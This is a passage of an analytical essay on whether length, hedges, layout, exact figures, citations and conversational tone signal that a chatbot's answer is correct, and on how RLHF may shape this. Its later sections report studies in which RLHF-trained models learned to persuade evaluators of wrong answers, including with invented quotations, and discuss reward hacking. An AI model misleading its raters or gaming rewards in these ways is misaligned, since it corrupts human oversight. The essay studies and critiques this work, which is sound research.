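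The finding is hard to trace to a study. Four Dots gives only a reference number for it, without authors, title or models, and its table of benchmarks uses the same number for HalluHard, a test of errors in realistic conversations. Yaseen, in *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, repeats the 34% with a slightly different list of words and cites no study. The two pages share several other figures, including an average of 3.7 weeks to discover an error in AI-assisted deal screening, so they are unlikely to be independent.

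MIT News describes a method from MIT researchers working on overconfidence. It compares a model's answers with those of a small group of similar models, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer many times. The method measures disagreement between answers and doesn't count confident words. The 34% figure has no traceable primary paper behind it, so it deserves no weight.

The measured rates also give little support to the general idea that, as Four Dots puts it, "The wronger the AI is, the more certain it sounds." In *Wrong with Confidence*, right answers sounded more certain, containing a hedge less than half as often as wrong ones.

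Suppose the 34% figure nevertheless held for that study's models, which used assertive wording in 2.1% of their wrong answers. About 1.6% of their right answers would then be assertive, and assertive wording would have an AUROC of 0.503. Yaseen advises readers to verify absolute language first. In the study's collection, doing so would have caught 11 of the 518 wrong answers and, if the 34% figure held, flagged about 10 right ones.

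### Headings, lists and tables

The French voting data from Zilinskas and colleagues show which answers people preferred, but nobody checked whether those answers were true. In Legal Research Bench, headings padded out some legal answers, but the benchmark did not test whether layout predicted false claims. This evidence therefore leaves open whether answers with headings and bullet points contain more errors or fewer.

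To test whether layout affects how an answer is judged, an experiment could turn a finished answer's prose into a list without changing any claim. The number of factual errors stays the same, so any change in a checker's or reader's verdict comes from the layout. To test whether format affects what the model writes, an experiment could ask it the same question many times, requesting prose half the time and a list the other half, and then check the claims.

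If 5% of claims are false in prose and 7% in lists, the researcher running the second experiment would need to check about 2,200 claims in each format, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 claims per answer, that is 110 answers in each format, and more if errors cluster within answers. The researcher would also have to compare answers with similar numbers of claims, because a list may be shorter.

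Layout may affect accuracy in some cases. A model that knows most of the entries in a table may invent the rest to fill the empty cells. A table of ten scientists with four facts about each has 40 claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, the table has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Table cells also leave less room than sentences for words like "probably". But a list may help a model cover each part of a question, and it makes individual claims easier to find and check. Only measurements of accuracy could show which effect is larger.

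### Exact figures

Given the same evidence, a more exact statement is never more likely to be true than a vaguer one that it implies, even though an exact figure sounds more knowledgeable. Suppose the evidence available to a model gives a 60% probability that an event happened in 1903, and 15% each for 1902 and 1904. The answer "in 1903" then has a 60% chance of being right, while "between 1902 and 1904" has a 90% chance.

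Across answers to different questions, exact figures could be associated with accuracy, even though asking for more exact figures would produce more errors. This is because the model's knowledge is a confounder. A model that knows a figure can state it, while one that doesn't may give a vague reply, like "It is very large" in Zhang and colleagues' study of verbosity.

An exact date tells a reader little about whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o gave two years for Nisar Ahmad Kakru's appointment as Chief Justice, one right and one wrong, and both look equally authoritative. The 34% statistic also looks authoritative because it includes a precise number, a month and a famous university. These examples can't show how often exact details are wrong. Measuring that would require asking a model the same questions with requests for exact and approximate answers, then checking both.

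### Citations

Unlike a heading or a confident tone, a citation gives the reader a source to check. Its presence is still weak evidence that an answer is correct, because references follow a regular pattern of names, title, journal and year, and a model trained to continue text can produce that pattern for a publication that doesn't exist.

Four Dots reproduces results from a Columbia Journalism Review test of news citations, with error rates of 94% for Grok-3 and 37% for Perplexity. The figures are second-hand and come from the same promotional page, but unlike the 34% claim, they have a named source that readers can consult. Grok-3's error rate was only 2.1% on one test of summarising documents, so a model can evidently summarise accurately and still be very bad at identifying where a news story came from. Both systems date from early 2025, and their successors may do much better.

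According to Four Dots, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had documented more than 120 cases by 2025 in which courts found quotations, citations or precedents that AI had invented. Of 23 such cases, 13 came from practising lawyers, so professional readers miss invented references too. These cases can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented references, because nobody knows how many filings cited only real cases or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

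A citation can also fail without being fabricated. The work may exist but have a different author or date, it may be cited correctly but not support the claim, or it may support the claim but be wrong itself. If 10 of 100 references are invented and another 20 are real but irrelevant, checking that each one exists will catch a third of the bad ones. The remaining checks are slower and harder, and in the DeepFact tests even specialists often misjudged claims when they worked alone.

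Finding no invented references in a small random check is weak evidence that the rest are real. If 2 of 10 references are invented, a reader who looks up 3 has a 53% chance of finding at least one of them, and a reader who looks up 5 has a 78% chance.

### What to check in each feature

| Feature | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| A hedge | Which claim it applies to, and whether a reliable source confirms that claim |
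| A plain or emphatic statement | The claims that matter most, since the absence of a hedge is no evidence that someone has verified them |
| An answer to an incomplete question | Which person, place or date the model assumed |
| A percentage of confidence | How often the same model was right at that percentage on similar questions |
| A list or table | Each entry separately, and whether all the entries concern the same subject |
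| An exact figure | Whether the original source has the same number, with the same unit, date and population |
| A citation | Whether the work exists, whether its author and date match, and whether the relevant passage supports the claim |

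## How readers respond to length and polish

A reader who believes an answer because it is long, or doubts it because it contains the word "perhaps", is reacting to a surface feature. Whether that reaction makes sense depends on how well the feature predicts whether an answer is correct. Researchers measure this by checking answers against the facts, without involving readers. To measure the feature's effect on belief, they show readers versions of an answer that differ in the feature but not in correctness, then compare how much the readers believe each version.

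Suppose long and short answers are equally likely to be right, and readers report this much confidence in them on average:

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 60% |

Length raises readers' confidence in an answer by 15 points, although it carries no information about whether the answer is right. Readers can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones slightly, since they are 5 points more confident in right answers, regardless of length. An experiment that used only wrong answers would detect the effect of length but not readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

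Readers have some reason to trust hedged answers less. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 36% of the hedged answers were right, compared with about 60% of the others. On similar questions, it would be reasonable for readers to lower their confidence by about 24 points when an answer is hedged, but a drop of 50 points would be an overreaction.

### Easy reading and belief

Psychologists have found that people partly mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, for a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

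Repetition has a similar effect, probably because a familiar statement is easier to process. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students rated plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their belief in the repeated statements rose, whether true or false, while their belief in new ones did not. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) lists this "truth effect" among the reasons fluent but false text from a language model can leave readers feeling deliberately deceived.

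These experiments don't apply directly to chatbots. Almost everything a current model writes is fluent, so fluency may make readers believe all its answers more without making them prefer one to another. Fluency also doesn't explain why a longer answer would be more convincing, since longer text takes more effort to read. If readers trust long answers more, they may be assuming that a writer with a lot to say knows the subject.

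### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The models are old, but the experiment was mainly about the readers.

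The first 122 participants saw the explanations as the models normally wrote them. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. The internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. The researchers chose questions that spanned the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in them.

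The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version of about nine words gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Different people saw the same question with different versions, so question difficulty could not explain the results.

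People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones (Bayes factor 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if there was a difference as if there was none). They were also more confident after short explanations than after the nine-word version (Bayes factor over 100). These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. But the longer text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the data were about four times as probable if there was no true difference as if there was one.

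The nine-word version gave no reasons, so part of this result reflects having an explanation rather than its length. The long and short explanations also differed in content because the model wrote each one separately. The experiment shows that more explanation raised confidence without improving judgment, but not whether padding alone would do the same.

### Medium-length answers and planted errors

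A smaller experiment found that people judged model responses most accurately when the responses were of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion written by GPT-5, and asked whether each response was correct. The researchers had planted an error in seven of the 15 responses by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning before it.

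They then sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. These are the probabilities of a correct judgment that their statistical model estimated, with the average of the two in the last column:

| Length | Accepting a right response | Rejecting a wrong response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | 48% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 68% |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 55% |

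With short responses, people scored slightly below the 50% that guessing would average, because they accepted wrong conclusions more often than right ones. If the pattern is real, a medium-length response might give enough reasoning to expose a bad conclusion, but not so much that readers miss the mismatch between the two. Steyvers and colleagues found no such benefit at any length.

The evidence for the peak is weak, however. There were only seven wrong responses, two or three at each length, and each problem appeared at only one length. A single problem with an unusually obvious mistake could have produced the high rejection rate for medium responses. The 95% confidence intervals for rejecting a wrong response are also wide: 13% to 42% for short responses, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. The experiment yielded 360 judgments, while the part of the Steyvers study that varied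 length yielded about 7,000 and compared different lengths on the same questions.

The tasks differed too. A close reader could find the error in a faulty response without outside knowledge, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. As one participant put it, "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Readers can't detect a false date in a biography this way. Friedman and colleagues recommend limiting length unless a user asks for more detail, but their longest response was only 150 words, so the results can't support a limit for the much longer answers that chatbots often give.

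### Confident tone in faulty reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied how certain an explanation sounded. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Separately, they randomly gave each explanation a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one or a confident one ("definitely", "it is evident that").

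| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

People reported errors about ten percentage points less often when the explanation sounded confident than when it sounded hedged. But the averages behind this comparison seem to include explanations with no planted error. Participants flagged 39% of the omissions, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, and the average of these rates, 58%, is well above any figure in the table. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations with no planted error. Part of the ten-point drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

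The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that readers missed some real flaws because of the tone. But an omitted step is not a false claim, so the experiment is weaker evidence about factual errors than about faulty reasoning in general.

Park and colleagues' figures don't establish that confident wording reduces scrutiny without affecting trust, the finding they emphasise. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, the average trust rating was 1.99 for those who flagged an error and 3.12 for those who missed it. If ten more people in every hundred missed an error, and each then trusted the model 1.13 points more, average trust would rise by only 0.11. The hedged and confident groups actually differed by 0.14, and the confidence interval around each average was about 0.18 either way. An experiment of this size could easily miss a change in trust that results directly from missed errors.

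### Conversational delivery of false health advice

Polish in a chatbot can also include a friendly, conversational manner. In *Chat but Verify*, a preregistered experiment, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). This Penn State University account gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

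Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that a machine is mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or sense emotion. A conversational reply makes that assumption less likely to come to mind, so people discount the advice less.

Because every participant received false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true advice from false. The style might instead raise their trust in all advice, as length did in the constructed example. That would still be dangerous when the advice is about ginger and cancer, but if an assistant were nearly always right, more trust could bring people's beliefs closer to the truth.

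In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied the chatbot's etiquette. They report that politeness made people less susceptible to the chatbot's false statements. Politeness overlaps with conversational style but isn't the same feature, and people are suspicious of health tips and hard quiz questions in different ways, so it would be a mistake to assume that friendliness always increases trust.

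People's ratings of a conversation can be a poor guide to whether it informed them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. The two versions made different arguments, so style alone can't account for the ratings. But arguing against a conspiracy produced more large changes of belief and greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on the posts.

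### Whether warnings and checks help

The health experiment also tested ways to make people more sceptical. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. One of these groups had to click it, and the other could choose. A fourth group had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

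People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so the optional button can't show how much checking changed their minds. The compulsory button is a fairer test because both sceptical and trusting people have to check. However, a check that lowers trust in false advice is useful only if it doesn't also lower trust in true advice, and this experiment included no true advice.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers as well as answers with minor or major hallucinations, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at detecting the hallucinations without significantly reducing how truthful they found the genuine answers. It worked better than the icon, perhaps because participants were there to rate accuracy and so had a reason to pay attention to the warning. A permanent notice under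 every chatbot reply is more like the icon.

Correcting a falsehood afterwards can also work. In the conspiracy experiments, corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. But Costello and colleagues knew which claims needed correcting, and someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot usually has nobody to tell them it is false.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

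If readers respond to "I am not sure", a developer could have the model use the phrase only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of such a policy from data they already had. Participants had seen confident, middling and doubtful explanations regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

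This is a simulation, because nobody in that experiment used a system whose hedges were reliable. People who had learned that the hedges were reliable might respond to them more strongly. But the live test in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* showed that the benefit depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its mistakes.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose their own final answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording helped them judge when the model was likely to be wrong, but it did not make their final answers more accurate.

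This is because doubting an answer doesn't supply a better one. If the model's choice among four options has a 39% chance of being right, the other three have about 20% each on average, so a person with no knowledge of the subject should keep the model's choice even while doubting it. When participants in the experiments overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They did better than they would have by switching at random, which suggests they had some knowledge of the subject. A well-placed hedge is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a doctor who can look up a dose or a student who can open a textbook.

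### Stakes, expertise and time

Most of these participants had little to lose by being wrong. Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat $5 or $8, and the people who read about ginger and chemotherapy were testing an assistant, not choosing a treatment. A 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo suggests that personal stakes affect how people respond to length. They gave students three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who would not have to take the exam found nine arguments more convincing than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who would have to take it agreed more when given nine strong arguments instead of three, but less when the arguments were weak.

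Length may therefore impress people most when they have nothing at stake in the answer, as is the case for many of the people who rate answers for RLHF. But high stakes alone don't protect readers, who also need to be able to judge the content. The students could tell whether an argument for an exam was weak, while a frightened patient reading about drug interactions may pay close attention and still be unable to spot a false claim.

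Steyvers and colleagues found no sign that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the other participants, a gap that chance could explain. These were lay people rating themselves, and none of the experiments had doctors judge medical answers. Specialists in the DeepFact tests often misjudged claims in their own fields when they worked alone, so real expertise may not be enough without time and sources.

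The experiments on length, tone and conversational style were all brief, so they don't show whether people who use a chatbot every day learn from its mistakes or come to depend on it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3% by the fourth week. The cause of the decline is uncertain because the study was small and the task may have become tedious, but participants showed no sign of learning to spot false items on their own.

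## Whether training for approval makes polish misleading

Readers tend to rate answers higher when they are long or sound confident, and RLHF trains models on ratings from people with similar habits. Even if the model makes no more mistakes as a result, this training could polish wrong answers as much as right ones, and polish would then no longer help readers tell them apart. If it polished wrong answers more than right ones, polish would become a sign of error.

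Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Here are three ways its polish could relate to its accuracy:

| | Right answers with polish | Wrong answers with polish | Polished answers that are right | Unpolished answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 60% | 30% | 75% | 46% |
| Uninformative | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Reversed | 90% | 95% | 59% | 75% |

The fourth column follows from Bayes' rule:

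$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{polished})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{polished})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{P(\text{polished}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{polished}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

In the first row the last fraction is 2, so the odds that a polished answer is right are 3 to 1. In the second row it is 1, so polish doesn't help a reader judge whether an answer is right. Someone who learned to trust polished answers in the first situation would overestimate their accuracy by 15 percentage points in the second, though the model makes as many errors as before.

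In the third row, polish slightly predicts error, with an AUROC of 0.525. Unpolished answers are now more likely to be correct than polished ones, but only 8% of answers are unpolished. Because the other 92% are polished, their accuracy can't fall far below the overall 60%. Most of the harm in the second and third rows therefore comes from readers who still treat polish as a sign of accuracy.

### From raters' taste to polished errors

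The argument that RLHF causes this has three steps:

1. People who compare answers partly reward style.
2. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score style too.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model can raise its score by adding polish, even where it can't find the right answer.

A mild taste for polish can have a large effect. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

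$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If raters choose the polished version of an otherwise identical answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new one and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds that an answer is polished by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

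Suppose the model starts with the rates in the first row of the table and can restyle its answers but not correct them. The share of right answers with polish rises from 60% to 99%, and the share of wrong answers with polish rises from 30% to 96%. A polished answer is then right 61% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal and also rewards content, but a 60–40 preference can make polish nearly useless as a sign of correctness.

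The three steps don't make polish a sign of error, because multiplying both odds by the same number leaves right answers more polished than wrong ones. Polish would become a sign of error only if raters rewarded it more in wrong answers than in right ones. They might do so if they catch mistakes in plain answers but miss them in polished ones.

### Style in human votes

Some of the best-known evidence for the first step comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high there and Claude so low. The analysis added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

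$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma d)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $d$ is the difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters appear to give to style. Each style feature can have its own $d$ and $\gamma$. The ranking changed once the analysis controlled for length and Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. According to Arena, as the site is now called, length was the dominant style factor and the Markdown effects were secondary.

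*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made a similar correction to a test judged by a language model. It estimated which answer the judge would prefer if both had the same length. The correlation between the test's ranking and Chatbot Arena's then rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the automatic judge had overvalued length even more than the human voters had, since removing an equally shared preference should not have brought the rankings closer.

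Such corrections have since become common. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends Arena's method to emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. But Arena's *Sentiment Control* warns that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers. Longer answers may likewise be more complete, so $\gamma$ measures a mixture of bias and reasonable preference.

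Voters don't always prefer the longer or more decorated answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set from Arena votes in which style and human preference conflict, without rewriting any of the answers.

None of these votes included a fact-check. *Style Over Substance* (2025) offers more direct evidence, reporting that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. When the researchers had evaluators score separate qualities instead of giving one overall rating, language-model judges improved significantly, particularly on factual accuracy, but crowd workers did not. The crowd workers may not have noticed the errors, in which case a separate score for accuracy could not help them.

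### Style in reward models

The usual starting point for the second step is *A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 paper on length and RLHF by Singhal and colleagues. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that longer answers are over-represented among the answers raters choose, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a proxy for quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model in the 2023 work, trained against a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes, learned to write long answers of lower quality.

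Later studies found many more such preferences. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five, including preferences for extra paragraphs, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models have biases, and discusses overconfidence, flattery of the user and a preference for the writing style of particular model families. In *From Lists to Emojis*, making less than 1% of the training data favour a format was enough to create a significant bias.

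A reward model can also have preferences that its raters don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gave four reward models pairs of answers that differed in one feature and compared their choices with people's. The mismatch was about 15% for structured layout, but over 50% for jargon and for vagueness, both of which the reward models favored much more than people did. Only the layout result fits the idea that a reward model simply learns human preferences.

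A style bias need not favour false claims. The preference for vagueness, for example, favours statements that are less likely to be wrong than exact ones.

For the third step, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF turned a slight preference for length into a much stronger one. The HelpSteer3 results on length are consistent with this. The evidence for all three steps is therefore good for length, but weaker for layout and a confident tone. Most of the evidence doesn't measure whether the polish was added to right or wrong answers.

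*Wrong with Confidence* provides a partial check on the result in current models. Hedges were still about twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so confident wording was weak evidence of correctness. It therefore seems closer to uninformative than to misleading. But the study did not test the same models before RLHF, so it can't show whether the training made confident wording less informative.

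### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen and colleagues had people judge models' outputs before and after RLHF. They wanted to know whether ordinary training for approval would make a model better at its task or only better at persuading people.

| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two answers about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argue for the choice | Write a Python program that solves a problem |
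| Model | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
| Standard of correctness | The choice of several readers with no time limit | Passing every test, 34 on average |
| Evaluators | 35 freelancers, including teachers, writers and editors | 10 students with Python experience |
| Time for each judgment | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For question answering, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They did this to imitate hurried people, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

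Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing which version of the model had written them. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
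| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. People also tried at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and running slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment.

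The first two rows also show which answers gained approval. Accuracy on the reading questions was about 50% before and after training, so the change in approval of wrong answers is the sum of the two changes in each row, and the change for right answers is the difference between them. Under the general reward, approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and only 2 points for right ones. Under the task-specific reward, it rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for right ones.

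Training made wrong answers more convincing without doing the same for right ones, as the reversed case would require. After the task-specific training, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, compared with the 50% or so expected if their approval had been unrelated to correctness. Their approval had therefore become a weak sign of error, though the excess over 50% is modest for a sample of 250.

### Persuasion is not the same as polish

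Changes in argument and evidence persuaded people more than changes in style. In the reading task, the starting model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures. One evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

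The incorrect programs became less tidy, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one case, the starting model's faulty program had a clear structure that helped people find the mistake. The later, less polished program was more misleading because it passed every test the evaluator wrote, even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

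Wen and colleagues studied how convincing an answer is as a whole. They did not hold length or layout fixed, or test how much each contributed, so their results can't show that a long answer or one with bullet points is more likely to be wrong.

They also ran a control that rewarded a choice only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. People then judged the answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. In the programming task, people's confidence also matched the results better.

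In the reading task, however, this reward didn't depend on the argument. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The control therefore supports the idea that rewarding approval made the wrong answers persuasive, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to give explanations that are both convincing and true.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and found serious problems. The code gave the model being trained only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. They asked GPT-4o whether these fragments contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86% to 89% did not.

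The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the passage. Their scores could therefore reflect whether the argument sounded plausible, but not whether the passage supported it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

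They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, and changed the prompts to make the model reason before answering and the reward model take verified quotations into account. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text in their summary, but their results don't quite support this. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, was still absent. The missing text clearly kept the model from learning to answer correctly, but the newer model or the new prompts may have removed the reward hacking.

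That definition is also stricter than the claim they were testing. Wen and colleagues needed to show only that people's approval rose much more than correctness did. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their study doesn't show how convincing their model's remaining wrong answers were. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong.

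The programming experiment had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They argued that real people with little time can't check a long passage either, and that many companies cut their inputs to save computing power. They added that they had never explicitly rewarded deception. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the re-analysis, objected that the original paper had presented its training as standard practice, not as a deliberately flawed simulation of it.

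Despite this criticism, the experiment is still evidence that rewarding plausibility can produce convincing errors when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to find the truth, because people accepted more wrong answers after the training. But we can't assume the effect would be the same size for developers whose raters have the source text and time to read it. The experiment most closely resembles real cases where raters judge claims they can't check.

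### Fluent errors without human raters

Models could produce fluent, confident errors even if no rater had ever rewarded style. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to pretraining. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen the date can state a wrong one in a grammatical sentence.

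Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone uses the model's own probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and false statements. If $err_{iiv}$ is the share it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of false statements it generates satisfies

$$err \ge 2\,err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model might plausibly make, and $\delta$ is a measure of its miscalibration. For birthdays missing from the training text, sorting is no better than guessing, so $err_{iiv}$ is close to ½. Each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, which makes the second term tiny. If every question were about such a birthday, a well-calibrated pretrained model would nearly always be wrong.

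A related result estimates a pretrained model's minimum error rate from how many facts appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the data is true. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

On this account, grammar and fluency were never good signs of truth, so RLHF can't have made them misleading. RLHF can change length, layout and confident tone, and whether it has made them misleading is still an open question. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF reduces some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Even if RLHF lowers the number of errors, it could make the remaining ones harder to spot.

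### When scoring rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues give a second explanation, which concerns confident tone more directly. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right gets a higher expected score by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was partial.

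They propose a penalty for errors that depends on a chosen confidence level $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is worthwhile only if this value is above 0. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above $t$.

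| Confidence needed, $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% confident | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
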